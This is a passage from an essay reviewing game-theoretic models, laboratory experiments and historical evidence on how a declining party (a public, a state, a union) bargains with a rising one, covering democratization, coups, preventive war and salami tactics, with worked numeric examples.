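In the illustration, extending the vote costs the elite 0.5 a year, or 10 in all. If q is 0.1, the elite prefers repression if each episode costs it less than about 3.4. If there will never be another threat, it has to repress only once, and prefers to do so if that costs less than 10. So a last window makes a lasting concession more valuable to the citizens, but also makes repression more attractive to the elite. Citizens who know this may have a reason to act while their rulers still expect future threats, though by the earlier argument that is also when rulers find it easiest to buy them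 off.

The choice also depends on inequality. Where incomes are fairly equal, the citizens have little to gain from a revolution, and the elite can ignore them or appease them with concessions. Where incomes are very unequal, a democratic majority would impose high taxes, so the elite prefers repression. Democracy emerges at intermediate levels of inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) begin *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the subject, by asking why Britain, Argentina, Singapore and South Africa took such different political paths. Acemoglu's lecture describes Singapore as a lasting nondemocracy with little repression, and South Africa before the end of apartheid as one that relied on repression.

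Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, identifies another reason rulers may refuse to share power. Doing so can make the opposition better able to use force, and the opposition cannot commit not to use that advantage. A ruler may therefore prefer to face a revolt now. Finland faced the same problem of a dangerous concession when it refused to give Stalin the islands. The problem applies more to reforms that give the opposition soldiers or arms than to those that give it votes.

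### Coups against the vote

In the 2000 model, the elite cannot take the vote back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2001) adds that possibility. The economy occasionally goes into recession, and coups and revolutions then cost less because there is less income to lose by disrupting production. The elite may extend the vote in one recession to prevent a revolution, then take the vote away in the next. Any coup the elite attempts succeeds and puts it back in charge, but destroys part of everyone's income that year.

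After democratization, the citizens have the commitment problem. During a recession they can cut taxes to make a coup less attractive, and they would like to promise to keep them low. But the elite knows that the majority will raise them again once the economy recovers and the danger of a coup passes.

In the earlier illustration, suppose the citizens have won the vote but can never again threaten a revolution. A tax of 0.5 every year costs the elite 10 in all, while a coup would cost it a one-time 4. If the elite could stage a coup in any year, the citizens could prevent it by charging only 0.2 a year, which also adds up to 4. They would have to keep the tax that low because a coup would always be possible. If a coup is possible in only one year in ten, the citizens can drop the tax to zero in that year, but the elite still expects to pay 0.5 in nine-tenths of the years that follow. Those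 future taxes are worth 8.55 today, more than the 4 a coup would cost, so the elite stages the coup and takes the vote away.

In the paper, a democracy is fully consolidated if a coup would cost the elite so much that the citizens can tax as they like. It is semiconsolidated if the citizens have to cut taxes in recessions to prevent one. If even a tax of zero would not prevent a coup, the country alternates between democracy and elite rule. Argentina, the paper's main example of this, introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912, lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and restored it in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

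Greater inequality makes a coup more likely, since a poorer majority votes for higher taxes. But the citizens' own strength does not help deter a coup in the model, where they cannot even revolt straight after one. They can therefore keep the vote after losing the power that won it, as long as anyone taking it away would still lose a lot.

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the cost of a coup as a fixed share of income and do not explain where it comes from. If some of it consists of strikes, or of clerks and soldiers refusing to obey the new government, it will shrink as those people become easier to replace. In the illustration where the elite can stage a coup in any year, the citizens can safely collect 0.2 a year when a coup costs 4. If the cost falls to 1, they can safely collect only 0.05 a year, even though they still have the vote.

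### Making a vote harder to take away

The 2001 paper also considers how citizens might protect a democracy while they control it.

Democratic governments can redistribute assets such as land or schooling instead of only taxing income. Once wealth is more equal, the majority wants lower taxes and the elite has less to gain from a coup. This works as long as assets are harder to take back than tax money. Acemoglu and Robinson think that land and education reforms after 1948 helped to stabilise democracy in Costa Rica. An elite can use the same method to avoid giving up power. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, partly out of fear of communist revolt. Neither became democratic until much later.

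But redistribution takes time, and the elite can anticipate it. In the model, a land reform that takes a year can provoke a coup where democracy would otherwise have been safe. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. After the Chilean coup, 43 percent of the land that Allende's government had expropriated went back to its former owners or otherwise left the reform. Owning land is therefore not necessarily safer than having a vote, since an elite that can cancel elections may also be able to cancel land titles.

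Citizens could also write a limit on taxes into the constitution. This solves their own commitment problem, because it assures the elite that taxes will stay low after the danger of a coup has passed. In the model, the citizens set the limit just low enough that a coup would leave the elite no better off, so the citizens keep the gain from avoiding a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that governments can amend constitutions, and leave what makes such limits last to future research.

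The most interesting possibility may be investment that pays off only under democracy, such as a business that depends on foreign trade and would lose its markets after a coup. If people expect democracy to last, more of them make such investments, including members of the elite. The elite would then lose more from a coup, so democracy does last. If people expect a coup, they do not invest, and a coup becomes more likely. Citizens need no force for this kind of protection, but it depends on expectations that could change quickly.

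### When the elite keeps its power

An elite can get around a vote without a coup. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008), citizens may keep the vote while the elite gets its way through means such as bribery, control of political parties or paramilitary violence.

Each year the elite and the citizens compete for control, and the stronger side decides how the labour market works and whether the country will be a democracy next year. The elite's strength depends on what its members spend on influence. The citizens' strength combines what they spend, a random amount that reflects how well they organise that year, and, if the country is a democracy, a fixed bonus that represents the vote.

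The elite has an advantage because it is small. Suppose 10 landowners employ 1,000 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. In a competitive labour market, the workers keep everything they produce. If the landowners can hold wages down, output falls by a tenth and the workers keep 60 percent of what remains. Each worker then loses 0.46 units and each landowner gains 36. The workers lose 460 units in total, more than the 360 that the landowners gain, but with so little at stake individually, a worker has much less reason to pay for a campaign against the system than a landowner has to pay for one in its favour.

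When the country becomes democratic, the elite needs more influence to win, so it spends more. If its money is as effective under democracy as it was before, it may spend just enough to cancel out the vote. The elite is then as likely to control the labour market as it would be without democracy, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance. They also consider a case where the political system is harder to change than economic policy. The result can be a captured democracy, which survives but keeps economic institutions that favour the elite.

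Their main example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained their freedom and the vote, but plantation owners kept a low-wage labour system in place through restrictions on workers' movement, disenfranchisement and lynching, and the region stayed relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century. Something similar may have happened in Italy. According to *Enfranchisement and Representation*, a 1912 reform trebled the electorate and raised the vote share of left-wing social reformers, but won them no more seats in parliament.

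If democracy gives the citizens a somewhat larger bonus, the elite has more to lose from it in future years and may spend so much more now that it ends up in control more often. The outcome reverses only when the bonus is large enough, and democracy can then become permanent. Measures that reduce what the elite gains from control also help the citizens. For instance, holding wages down is less profitable if workers can easily move to another employer.

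In this model, the citizens' strength always has a random part, so the elite can never be sure of winning. If the citizens permanently lost the ability to organise, the elite would know exactly how much it had to spend to overcome the vote. The vote would then protect the citizens only if that amount was more than control was worth to the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson did not work out this case, but it suggests that a weak vote would be worth little to citizens with no other power.

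### Where the strength of institutions comes from

Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, objects that models of this kind explain why rulers give up power to institutions but assume that those institutions can stop them from taking it back. Acemoglu's lecture leaves a similar question open, namely why the transition to democracy is credible and why nobody reverses it.

In Luo's own model, no constitution or court can hold the ruler to a deal. A ruler and an opposition divide an income, and the ruler sometimes gets a chance to become stronger, up to a physical limit set by things like geography and military technology. When the ruler is stronger, the ruler is more likely to win a fight and the opposition has fewer chances to start one. The two can still share power permanently if they agree on a level of strength that the ruler must not exceed, because the opposition would fight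 if the ruler exceeded it.

These agreements are possible only if the physical limit is neither extremely high nor extremely low. Raising the limit can sometimes help, because it makes the opposition more willing to punish a first step towards domination. But if the limit is extremely high, nothing can make the ruler's restraint believable. Even when an agreement is possible, mutual suspicion alone may prevent it and cause a conflict. If a public were permanently losing its power to resist, probably no agreement would last, since Luo's ruler shows restraint only out of fear of an opposition that can still fight.

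Divisions among the powerful could provide some protection that does not depend on the public's strength. Suppose three generals share power and none is stronger than the other two together. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker, so the weaker has a reason to refuse. An arrangement like this can survive without outside enforcement. However, it protects the generals, and would protect ordinary citizens only if the generals could not abolish the citizens' rights without risking their own.

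## Models of restraint: when a declining party does better by waiting

In the one-step example, where A's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 in a single year, B fights. That choice depends on how much a conflict would destroy, how quickly power shifts, how much B knows about the shift, and the assumption that a victory settles matters for good. A change in any of these can make waiting the better choice, even for a B that is patient, united and well able to fight.

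### The cost of fighting

The example assumes that fighting destroys 20 percent of every prize. If B makes the offers, fighting is worth 9.60 to B and waiting is worth 9.36, so B prefers to fight. B would prefer to wait if fighting destroyed more than about 21 percent of each prize.

If A makes the offers, as in Fearon's model of preventive war, the expected losses from conflict restrain B much less. B then attacks in the first year unless fighting would destroy more than about 84 percent of each prize. High expected losses therefore explain restraint well when the declining party has some say over the terms, but poorly when its rulers dictate the terms and power shifts all at once.

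### A slower shift

Suppose A's chance of winning still rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but in three equal yearly steps. If B makes the offers, it can now keep the whole prize for three years instead of one. A accepts because getting 0.56 of each prize from the fourth year on is worth more to it than fighting today. For B, the three whole prizes are worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 2.85 today, and keeping 0.44 of every later prize is worth 7.54. Waiting is worth about 10.40 to B and fighting 9.60, so B waits.

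If A makes the offers, B still fights at once. A can offer B all of this year's prize, but by next year B's chance of winning a war will have fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, and A will then offer B only what a war would be worth to it, which is 8.00. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 8.00 = 8.60 to B, which is less than it expects from fighting now.

| How A's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | B fights now | B waits and makes the offers | B waits and A makes the offers |
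|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 9.60 | 9.36 | 5.56 |
| Three steps of 0.10 | 9.60 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| Ten steps of 0.03 | 9.60 | 13.18 | 9.66 |

The last two columns again give the most B could get by waiting. When A makes the offers, it can keep the peace only if a single prize can make up for B's loss in any one year. With these numbers, B's decline must be spread over at least nine equal steps.

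### When the rising party sets the pace

A rising party can often choose how fast it rises. An employer, for example, can replace a tenth of its workers each year instead of all of them at once. Powell (2013), in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, studies governments that face an armed opposition and asks how fast they will try to disarm it.

Suppose A makes the offers and chooses the ten steps of 0.03. Fighting is worth 9.60 to B this year. Next year it will be worth 9.12, or 8.66 after discounting. To keep B from fighting now, A has to make up the difference, so it gives B about 0.94 of this year's prize. B's share then shrinks slightly each year, reaching 0.72 in the tenth. In the eleventh year it falls to 0.24 and stays there.

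The payment falls suddenly when the shift ends because A no longer has any loss of strength to compensate B for. The first year's payment has two parts: 0.48 is what B's present strength would earn it if power were not shifting, and 0.46 compensates B for the strength it will lose by the following year.

A does not have to promise to keep to this schedule, because B could still fight if A offered it too little or rose much faster, provided B noticed in time. A also has little reason to hurry. The schedule is worth 10.40 to A, compared with 6.40 for a war today, and with a discount factor of 0.95, A would get the same 10.40 from any slower schedule.

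But A must be patient, because it keeps only about 0.06 of the first prize and waits ten years for most of its gain. If its discount factor were below about 0.88, it would rather fight now than make the payments. A ruler who expects to lose office within a few years might well discount the future that heavily. This is an example of Chadefaux's result that bargaining can break down when the rising side values the future less than the declining side does.

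### Whether the public has made a mistake

By waiting, the public got exactly what a revolt was worth, 9.60, and avoided a 0.4 chance of ending up with nothing. Within the model, waiting was not a mistake, although the public got none of the surplus from avoiding a conflict because A made all the offers. By the eleventh year, the public had less than a quarter of the prize, a 0.3 chance of winning a revolt and no history of resistance. To someone who first saw it then, it would look as if it had failed to notice its own decline.

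Waiting is no longer better than fighting if the early payments never come. A public that receives nothing for ten years and 0.24 of each prize from then on gets only 2.87 in total present value. This would not happen in the model, because B sees each offer before deciding whether to fight. It would fight in the first year if A offered less than 0.94. A real public may be slower to notice. If it realises after three unpaid years that no compensation is coming, a revolt in the fourth year is worth about 7.00 in today's terms.

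This suggests that if rulers are making concessions to a declining public in return for its waiting, its share should be well above what it could get through its present strength alone. If its share is only holding steady, it is probably not getting enough to make waiting sensible.

Waiting also leaves later generations worse off. The people alive in the first ten years get between 0.94 and 0.72 of each prize. Everyone after them gets 0.24, whereas a revolt at the start would have given them 0.48 on average. Their loss has little effect on the result because, with a discount factor of 0.95, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 8 percent of its value.

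Suppose the public gives later generations more weight and uses a discount factor of 0.99. A revolt is then worth 48.0 to it and the ten-step schedule only 29.6. Even paying the public the whole prize in each of the first ten years would not make up the difference. To prevent a revolt, A would have to spread the shift over at least 46 years.

The first generation could instead save part of what it receives. If it lived on 0.48 of each prize and invested the rest of its share at about 5.3 percent, the return that matches a discount factor of 0.95, its fund would be worth 4.8 whole prizes by the eleventh year. The fund could then pay out 0.24 a year forever, bringing later generations back up to 0.48. This would secure their share only if A could not seize the fund once A became strong.

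### One slice at a time

In these examples A grows stronger whatever B does. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) studies a case where A grows stronger because B makes concessions. The two states divide territory. Each year A proposes a new division, and B accepts it or goes to war. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before, so every concession weakens B the next year.

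Fearon proved that B does not fight over the first concession, even though it knows that more demands will follow. This holds as long as the two sides can divide the territory as finely as they like and a small change in territory makes only a small change in the odds. A can then always find a demand small enough that B is just willing to accept it. Fearon borrows Schelling's term "salami tactics" for the result, in which A takes the territory in a series of thin slices.

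In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. A then takes the same amount each year:

slice = c_B(1 − δ)²

If a war would cost B a one-time 4 and the discount factor is 0.95, the slice is 0.01 of the territory per year. A state that starts with 0.4 of the territory therefore needs 60 years to take the rest. B foresees this but gives way every time, because at the start a prize 60 years away is worth less than 5 percent of its full value to B, and B has less to fight with at every later point.

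Fearon compares this with a dispute over something that has no effect on power. A would then take an extra 0.2 in the first year and never ask for more. When its future strength is at stake, B resists much harder and gives up only 0.01 a year. It takes B twenty years to lose the same 0.2, but it keeps losing more after that.

Whether they ever stop depends on how much each slice changes the chance of winning. If that chance moves only half as far as the territory does, and the cost of war is the same, A stops when B still has a tenth of the territory, because B now values its remaining land more than the little strength it loses with each slice. If the chance of winning moves further than the territory does, whichever side starts too far behind loses nearly everything. That side can even be A, which then has to make the concessions although it makes all the offers.

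Fearon mentions a dictator bargaining with an opposition over civil liberties, and thinks it might be most realistic for the dictator to make the offers. Under his model, some liberties in such a dispute seem to matter far more than others. Unlike losing a subsidy, losing the right to form unions or publish criticism also makes a public less able to resist the next demand.

War can still happen in the model if one concession would sharply change the odds, or if B has no way to concede just a little. A patient enough B then refuses, and A fights if it prefers war to the existing division. Otherwise nothing changes. Powell points out that even a tiny jump in the odds can cause war here only because Fearon assumes that fighting causes a one-time loss, which matters little to very patient parties. If fighting instead destroys a fraction of every prize, the jump has to be large. A public may therefore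 resist canceling an election but accept twenty small changes to election rules.

*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without provoking a major war, describes this method as attractive when retaliation would be damaging and the other side is unlikely to reverse a gain. It also helps if the expanding state can seize things easily, has more to gain later, and can calm fears about what it will do next. Calming fears plays no part in Fearon's model, where B knows exactly what is coming and gives way anyway. A rising party that can also persuade its opponent that each gain is the last could presumably take more at a time.

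### Slow shifts that still cause war

Gradual change may not be safe, even though these results seem to imply that it is. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, found that a slow shift can cause war if it goes on for long enough.

Powell's inefficiency condition compares the bargaining surplus with the growth in A's power over one year. But B can look further ahead than that. Over any number of years n, the most it can get by waiting is every prize until then, plus whatever A will have to leave it afterwards. Bargaining therefore also fails if

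δⁿM_A(t+n) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

This is Powell's condition with n years in place of one.

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 1 in eight equal yearly steps, and fighting again destroys a fifth of each prize. The first step increases A's power by 0.82, far less than the surplus of 4.00, and no later step increases it by more. But after eight years A will be able to take everything by fighting, which will be worth 16.00 to A then and is worth 10.61 today. That is 4.21 more than the 6.40 A could get by fighting now, so the increase exceeds the surplus. B could get at most 9.39 by waiting but 9.60 by fighting now, so it fights in the first year, even if it makes all the offers.

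If the same rise takes nine years, B can wait. When both sides are more patient, slower shifts can also be dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.99, war is certain even if A takes 42 years to rise to complete dominance, gaining less than 0.015 a year.

Krainin and Fearon seem to disagree because they make different assumptions about who controls the shift in power. In Fearon's model, A can make each slice small enough that B will accept it. In Krainin's, neither side can slow the shift. Population growth works like this, and so might a new technology that many competing firms adopt, since no single firm could slow the change by holding back. The peaceful ten-step schedule is possible only if someone can set the pace.

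The total size of the shift matters too. In the example where A rises to 0.7 and B makes the offers, two steps are enough to make waiting better than fighting. Krainin's result therefore applies mainly to a party that expects to lose most of its power and cares about the distant future.

### Not knowing whether power is shifting

In the models so far, B knows exactly how its power will change. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study the case where B may be unable to see whether A is building up its power.

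Suppose B makes the offers, and A can invest this year to raise its chance of winning a war next year from 0.4 to 0.7. If B can see the investment, the threat of war deters A from making it. The peace depends on B's readiness to fight, even though B appears to be doing nothing.

If B cannot see the investment, it has to guess whether A is investing. When A is not investing, B can keep 0.68 of every prize, which is worth 13.60. When A is investing in secret, B gets 0.68 this year and 0.44 from then on, which is worth 9.04. Fighting is worth 9.60 either way. Fighting when A is not investing would therefore leave B 4.00 worse off than waiting, while waiting when A is investing would leave it only 0.56 worse off than fighting. B does better to wait unless it thinks the chance that A is investing is above about 88 percent.

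If the declining side always waited, its rival would gain by arming whenever the cost was low enough, and waiting would then be a mistake. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the declining side may sometimes attack without conclusive evidence, and that some of its targets will not have been arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Uncertainty can therefore make the declining side too patient with a party that is rising in secret and too impatient with one that is not.

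Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, adds that suspicion can build up over time. In this model, a rising state wants to delay negotiations until it is stronger. A state whose power is not changing would prefer an early settlement, but illness, bad communications or trouble at home can also delay its talks. The other side can see the delay but not the reason for it. If it attacked every time talks stalled, it would fight many unnecessary wars, so it tolerates some delay. As a result, a rising state can sometimes complete even a large shift in power before the other side acts.

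Repeated delays are stronger evidence that A is rising. Suppose B initially sees a 20 percent chance that A is rising. A rising state always delays, while any other state has a 50 percent chance of being held up in each round. After one delay, B should put the chance that A is rising at 33 percent. After three delays it should be 67 percent, and after five it should be 89 percent, a level that would make B fight in the previous example.

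Dong interprets Japan's behaviour before its 1904 war with Russia in this way. When talks over Manchuria began in 1903, Russian diplomats blamed their slow replies on bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the Emperor's holiday plans. The Japanese accepted these explanations at first, but after some months they decided that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces, and went to war. In 1915 Japan was making demands of China, and the Chinese foreign minister drew out the talks while his colleagues secretly looked for support abroad. Japan did not find the delay suspicious, kept negotiating, and eventually had to reduce its demands.

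A public whose government keeps postponing a promised reform has to make the same kind of inference. The public learns very little from the first postponement. By the fifth, it should be suspicious, but it may also be weaker.

### Victories that settle nothing

In the examples so far, whoever wins a fight keeps the prize forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars end differently. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended before either side won a total military victory. If both states survive and one is still going to grow stronger, the commitment problem that caused the war remains, and the declining side has suffered the losses of fighting without solving it.

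Fighting is worth much less if victory is temporary. Suppose, in the one-step example where A makes the offers, that a victory gives B control for only ten years. A then returns with a 0.7 chance of winning, and B can keep only what a second war would be worth to it. This reduces the value to B of fighting now from 9.60 to about 5.23. Accepting A's terms is worth up to 5.56, so B should accept them even though its power is about to collapse.

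A union may do better by waiting if the machines it opposes are getting cheaper every year. It can win a strike this year, but next year its strike fund will be smaller and the employer will have better machines. Unless the strike can win lasting concessions, the members may be right to keep working and save their wages.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev show how fighting might solve a commitment problem by modeling war as a series of battles, each of which uses up resources. Eventually so little is left to win that both sides can credibly threaten to resist a new attack, and peace becomes possible. By then, both may be worse off than if they had handed over the whole prize at the start. A declining party may therefore do better not to fight, even when fighting would produce a lasting settlement.

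### When the declining party is a whole population

Unlike B, a population is made up of many decision-makers, and the collective action problem may keep it from acting even when acting would leave it much better off. Its leaders and older members may consider only the generous payments of the first ten years, because they do not expect to be there when the public's share falls to 0.24. People who judge their strength by how well their rulers treat them may feel most secure while they are losing power, since that is when their rulers have the most reason to pay them.

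## Laboratory experiments on bargaining under shifting power

In the models, a declining party compares what it could win by fighting today with what it will get if it waits. Experimenters have paid students to play simplified games based on these models to see whether people reason this way. The players know the odds and the costs, so the experimenters can check their choices against the models' predictions.

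### A longer future

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's model of preventive war almost unchanged. A computer paired 72 students anonymously, and in each pair player A offered player B a share of a $1 prize. If B accepted, they then bargained over another prize. If B refused, each paid 20 cents and the computer drew a winner, who took that prize and every later one. A's chance of winning the draw was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from then on.

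After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability. This probability serves as the discount factor, because a later prize is worth less if the game may end before then. For half the students it was 0.7. Fighting at once was then worth 2.13 prizes to B and waiting was worth at most 1.56, so B should have refused any first offer. For the other half it was 0.3, and B should have accepted any first offer of at least 0.73.

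Students played 11 partners in turn, then repeated the series. In the second series, B refused 63 percent of first offers when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short. The difference is small, but many offers in the short game were below 0.73, so B was right to refuse them. Among offers of 0.7 or more, B refused 61 percent in the long game and 35 percent in the short one, compared with the model's predictions of roughly 100 percent and zero.

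People here fought more when they expected to keep dealing with each other, because a longer future gave the declining player more to lose. In many other experiments, people cooperate more when they expect this.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found the same effect in a game where neither side is declining. They had 72 UCLA students choose between "split" and "flip". If both players chose "split", each got half of a 100-point prize every round but spent 30 points on arms. If either chose "flip", a fight destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize, and a random draw decided who got the rest. The winner then took every later prize without spending anything on arms.

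| Chance that the game continues | Average value of splitting | Average value of flipping | Players who chose to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

In the longest game, players still chose to split about a third of the time, but only 8 percent of pairs settled, because either player could start a conflict alone.

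Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, studied private information and the commitment problem separately and found that the commitment problem sharply increased fighting. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference to fighting.

### A larger shift

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied the size of the shift, which Tingley had kept constant, in an experiment with 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, each with a prize of 10 tokens. The rising player offers a share of the first prize, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight at either stage is over all 20 tokens, cancels any earlier offer and costs each player 5 tokens. In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning a fight falls from 0.8 in the first stage to 0.3 in the second.

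Fighting at once is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has little reason to offer anything in the second, so the declining player should fight. In another version, the declining player's chance of winning starts at 0.7. Fighting is then worth 9 tokens, and an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent a fight. Declining players fought in the first stage in 57 percent of games in the basic version and 41 percent in the other.

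Abbink and his co-authors conclude that a larger shift in power causes more preventive wars. But the two versions differ in the declining player's initial strength as well as the size of the shift. In this game, the model's prediction would be the same if the declining player's chance fell to 0.4 instead of 0.3, since the rising player could still offer nothing in the second stage. The experiment shows that people fight more readily when they have more to gain by fighting now, but not how they would respond to a larger fall from the same starting point.

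### Too much fighting and too little

In two more versions, Abbink and colleagues kept the odds at 0.8 and 0.3 and changed the cost of fighting. The last column of the table covers only games in which the rising player offered the whole first prize.

| Version | Value of fighting at once | Model's prediction | Fought in first stage | Fought when offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | peace | 27% | 8% |
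| Chance starts at 0.7 | 9 | peace | 41% | 25% |
| Basic version | 11 | war | 57% | 47% |
| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | war | 72% | 65% |

The model predicts a sudden jump from no fighting to constant fighting once a fight is worth more than 10 tokens. Instead, fighting increased gradually with its value, so people fought too often below that threshold and not often enough above it.

In the basic version, waiting was hardly a mistake. A declining player could take 10 tokens for certain, or fight for an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. The fight was worth one token more on average, about three US cents, so a slightly cautious person would turn it down. Caution is a weaker explanation for waiting in games where fighting cost only 1 token. A fight was then worth 5 tokens more than the best possible offer, but about a third of the players who received that offer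 still accepted it.

A sense of fairness seems to have caused some of the unnecessary fighting. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but declining players often refused less than 10. Rising players soon offered 10 almost every time, and fighting nearly disappeared in the later rounds.

Declining players also sometimes fought in the second stage, when they could no longer gain by it. In the basic version they did so in 11 percent of the games that reached that stage, almost always because they had been offered less than 10 tokens in total. A weakened party always gives way in Fearon's model, but real people sometimes accept a loss to punish unfair treatment, which makes a threat to resist later a little more believable.

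### Promises, payments and contracts

In the first stage of the Nanjing game, the rising player also had to announce a plan for the second stage but could change it later. These announcements had no detectable effect on fighting. Declining players were right to ignore them, since second-stage offers in the basic version averaged only about half a token.

Letting the players message each other for two minutes before each round worked much better, reducing fighting from 57 to 29 percent. Pairs often agreed to split the 20 tokens equally, with the declining player getting either 10 now and nothing later or 5 in each stage. A declining player who took 5 now was relying on the other player's promise of 5 more later. Declining players refused 66 percent of 5-token offers without conversation and 31 percent with it.

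Keeping the same partner and role for all 20 rounds reduced fighting to 37 percent. But each new round again gave the declining player a 0.8 chance of winning, and so another opportunity to punish a greedy partner. The player was in a similar position to the citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, whose threat keeps returning. A public that is losing its power for good would not have these repeated opportunities.

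In another version, the computer held the rising player to the announced plan. The model predicts no fighting in this version, because the rising player can promise 11 tokens over the two stages. Declining players still fought in 44 percent of games, partly because 42 percent of the binding offers were worth less than 11 tokens. Declining players rejected 60 percent of these low offers and 32 percent of the offers worth 11 or more. Binding offers nevertheless raised the declining player's average earnings from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens and left the rising player's almost unchanged, whereas in the model the rising player gets the whole benefit.

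Side payments have had mixed results. Abbink and colleagues report that *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) found payments to reduce conflict only when accepting one bound the recipient not to fight. In *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, recipients could take the money and fight anyway, yet some pairs still used payments to avoid conflict. Pairs were 44 percent more likely to avoid conflict when players had earned their roles than when the experimenters assigned them at random. Larger offers were more likely to prevent conflict, but players whose offers failed spent more on fighting.

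In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2013), Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues put 198 American students into pairs that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, a coin toss awarded one player a $1 prize that could not be divided. Either player could reject the result and start a contest, in which spending more raised the chance of winning. The loser of the toss would get nothing by accepting the result but could expect about 25 cents from a contest, so the model predicts that losers will always refuse.

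Pairs avoided a contest 54 percent of the time when the experimenters imposed the toss. When both players had to opt in, pairs avoided a contest 41 percent of the time if the toss was free and 20 percent of the time if it cost each player 5 cents. Few pairs were willing to pay, but 76 percent of the tosses they paid for ended in agreement. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that paying showed good faith and deterred people who did not intend to accept a loss.

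This is encouraging evidence that people can keep agreements nobody enforces. But the odds in this game stayed even, so whoever lost one toss had a 50% chance of winning the next. Accepting a loss makes sense if the other player is likely to do the same next time. A declining party has less reason to expect the other side to reciprocate its restraint.

### Public support for preventive force

Survey experiments can vary an expected loss of power without asking people to play a game. In Tingley's *Rising Power on the Mind*, 1,372 American respondents read about an imaginary island divided between the United States and another country. The other country would become either slightly or much more powerful, and it now wanted a small part of the American territory. Some respondents also read that both governments would publicly commit to the new division. All respondents then chose whether the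 United States should accept the proposal or reject it and face a conflict.

Without a public commitment, respondents were significantly more likely to reject the proposal when the other country was going to become much more powerful. This is more direct evidence about the effect of a shift's size than the Nanjing experiment provides, although respondents saw only a verbal description and had nothing at stake. When asked to explain their choice, they most often wrote about using American power while it lasted, though many wrote about the costs of war or alternatives to force.

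In the survey, a public commitment removed the effect of the larger shift, even though nothing in the story would enforce it. The Nanjing students ignored the rising player's announced plans, but they had played many rounds and seen how little rising players offered once those players were strong. The survey respondents had no such experience. A public facing a decline for the first time may be more like the survey respondents, and therefore too willing to rely on a promise.

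Tingley gave another 1,388 people a version in which the United States had become stronger. Most did not want it to take more of the island, even after reading that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division. People seem to worry more about another country's growing power than about their own country's. Citizens who think their government is on their side may also be slow to worry about its growing power over them, though the experiment did not test this.

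### From two players to a public

These experiments show that many people can understand a commitment problem and act on it, but they are weaker evidence of how often a public would do so.

The experiments differ from real uprisings in their stakes. The models' predictions depend on relative payoffs, so a game played for cents can test their logic. But Abbink and colleagues gave every player 5 tokens a round to cover any losses, and a player who lost a fight could try again a few minutes later. A failed uprising can lead to prison or death, and participants may never get another chance. Most people would probably be more cautious in an uprising than in the experiment.

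The number of people matters even more. In the two-player games, a declining player who wants to fight can do so alone. Suppose each of 100,000 citizens independently has a 57 percent chance of being willing to revolt. Enough of them will almost always be willing if success requires half, and almost never if it requires two-thirds. The experiments also leave out the collective action problem.

The players also knew exactly how and when their odds would change, so the experiments cannot show whether people would recognise a decline in time to act. Tingley used a single sudden shift, as did Abbink and colleagues, and such a shift is much easier to see than a decline spread over decades.

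Practice may also matter. In Tingley's first series, players refused 54 percent of first offers in the long game and 55 percent in the short one, with a clear difference only among the more generous offers. The overall gap appeared in the second series, after each student had played 11 partners.

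## Counts of wars and of declining great powers

Many declining players in the Nanjing experiment fought at once. Estimates of how often declining states do the same depend on whether researchers start with a list of wars or a list of declines. In the wars, they often find that one side attacked out of fear of decline, but most of the declines passed without a war.

### Starting from wars

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. That period had only about half a dozen great-power wars, including the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War.

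If a preventive motive turns up in every war, it may be too easy to find. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, suggests that in 1870 France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. A historian could then find a preventive motive whichever side had started the war. Governments also disguise their motives. Some want a war but let the other side begin it, and others call a war of conquest preventive because that sounds more respectable. Levy argues that only evidence about what leaders wanted can settle such cases, since leaders with different motives may behave the same way.

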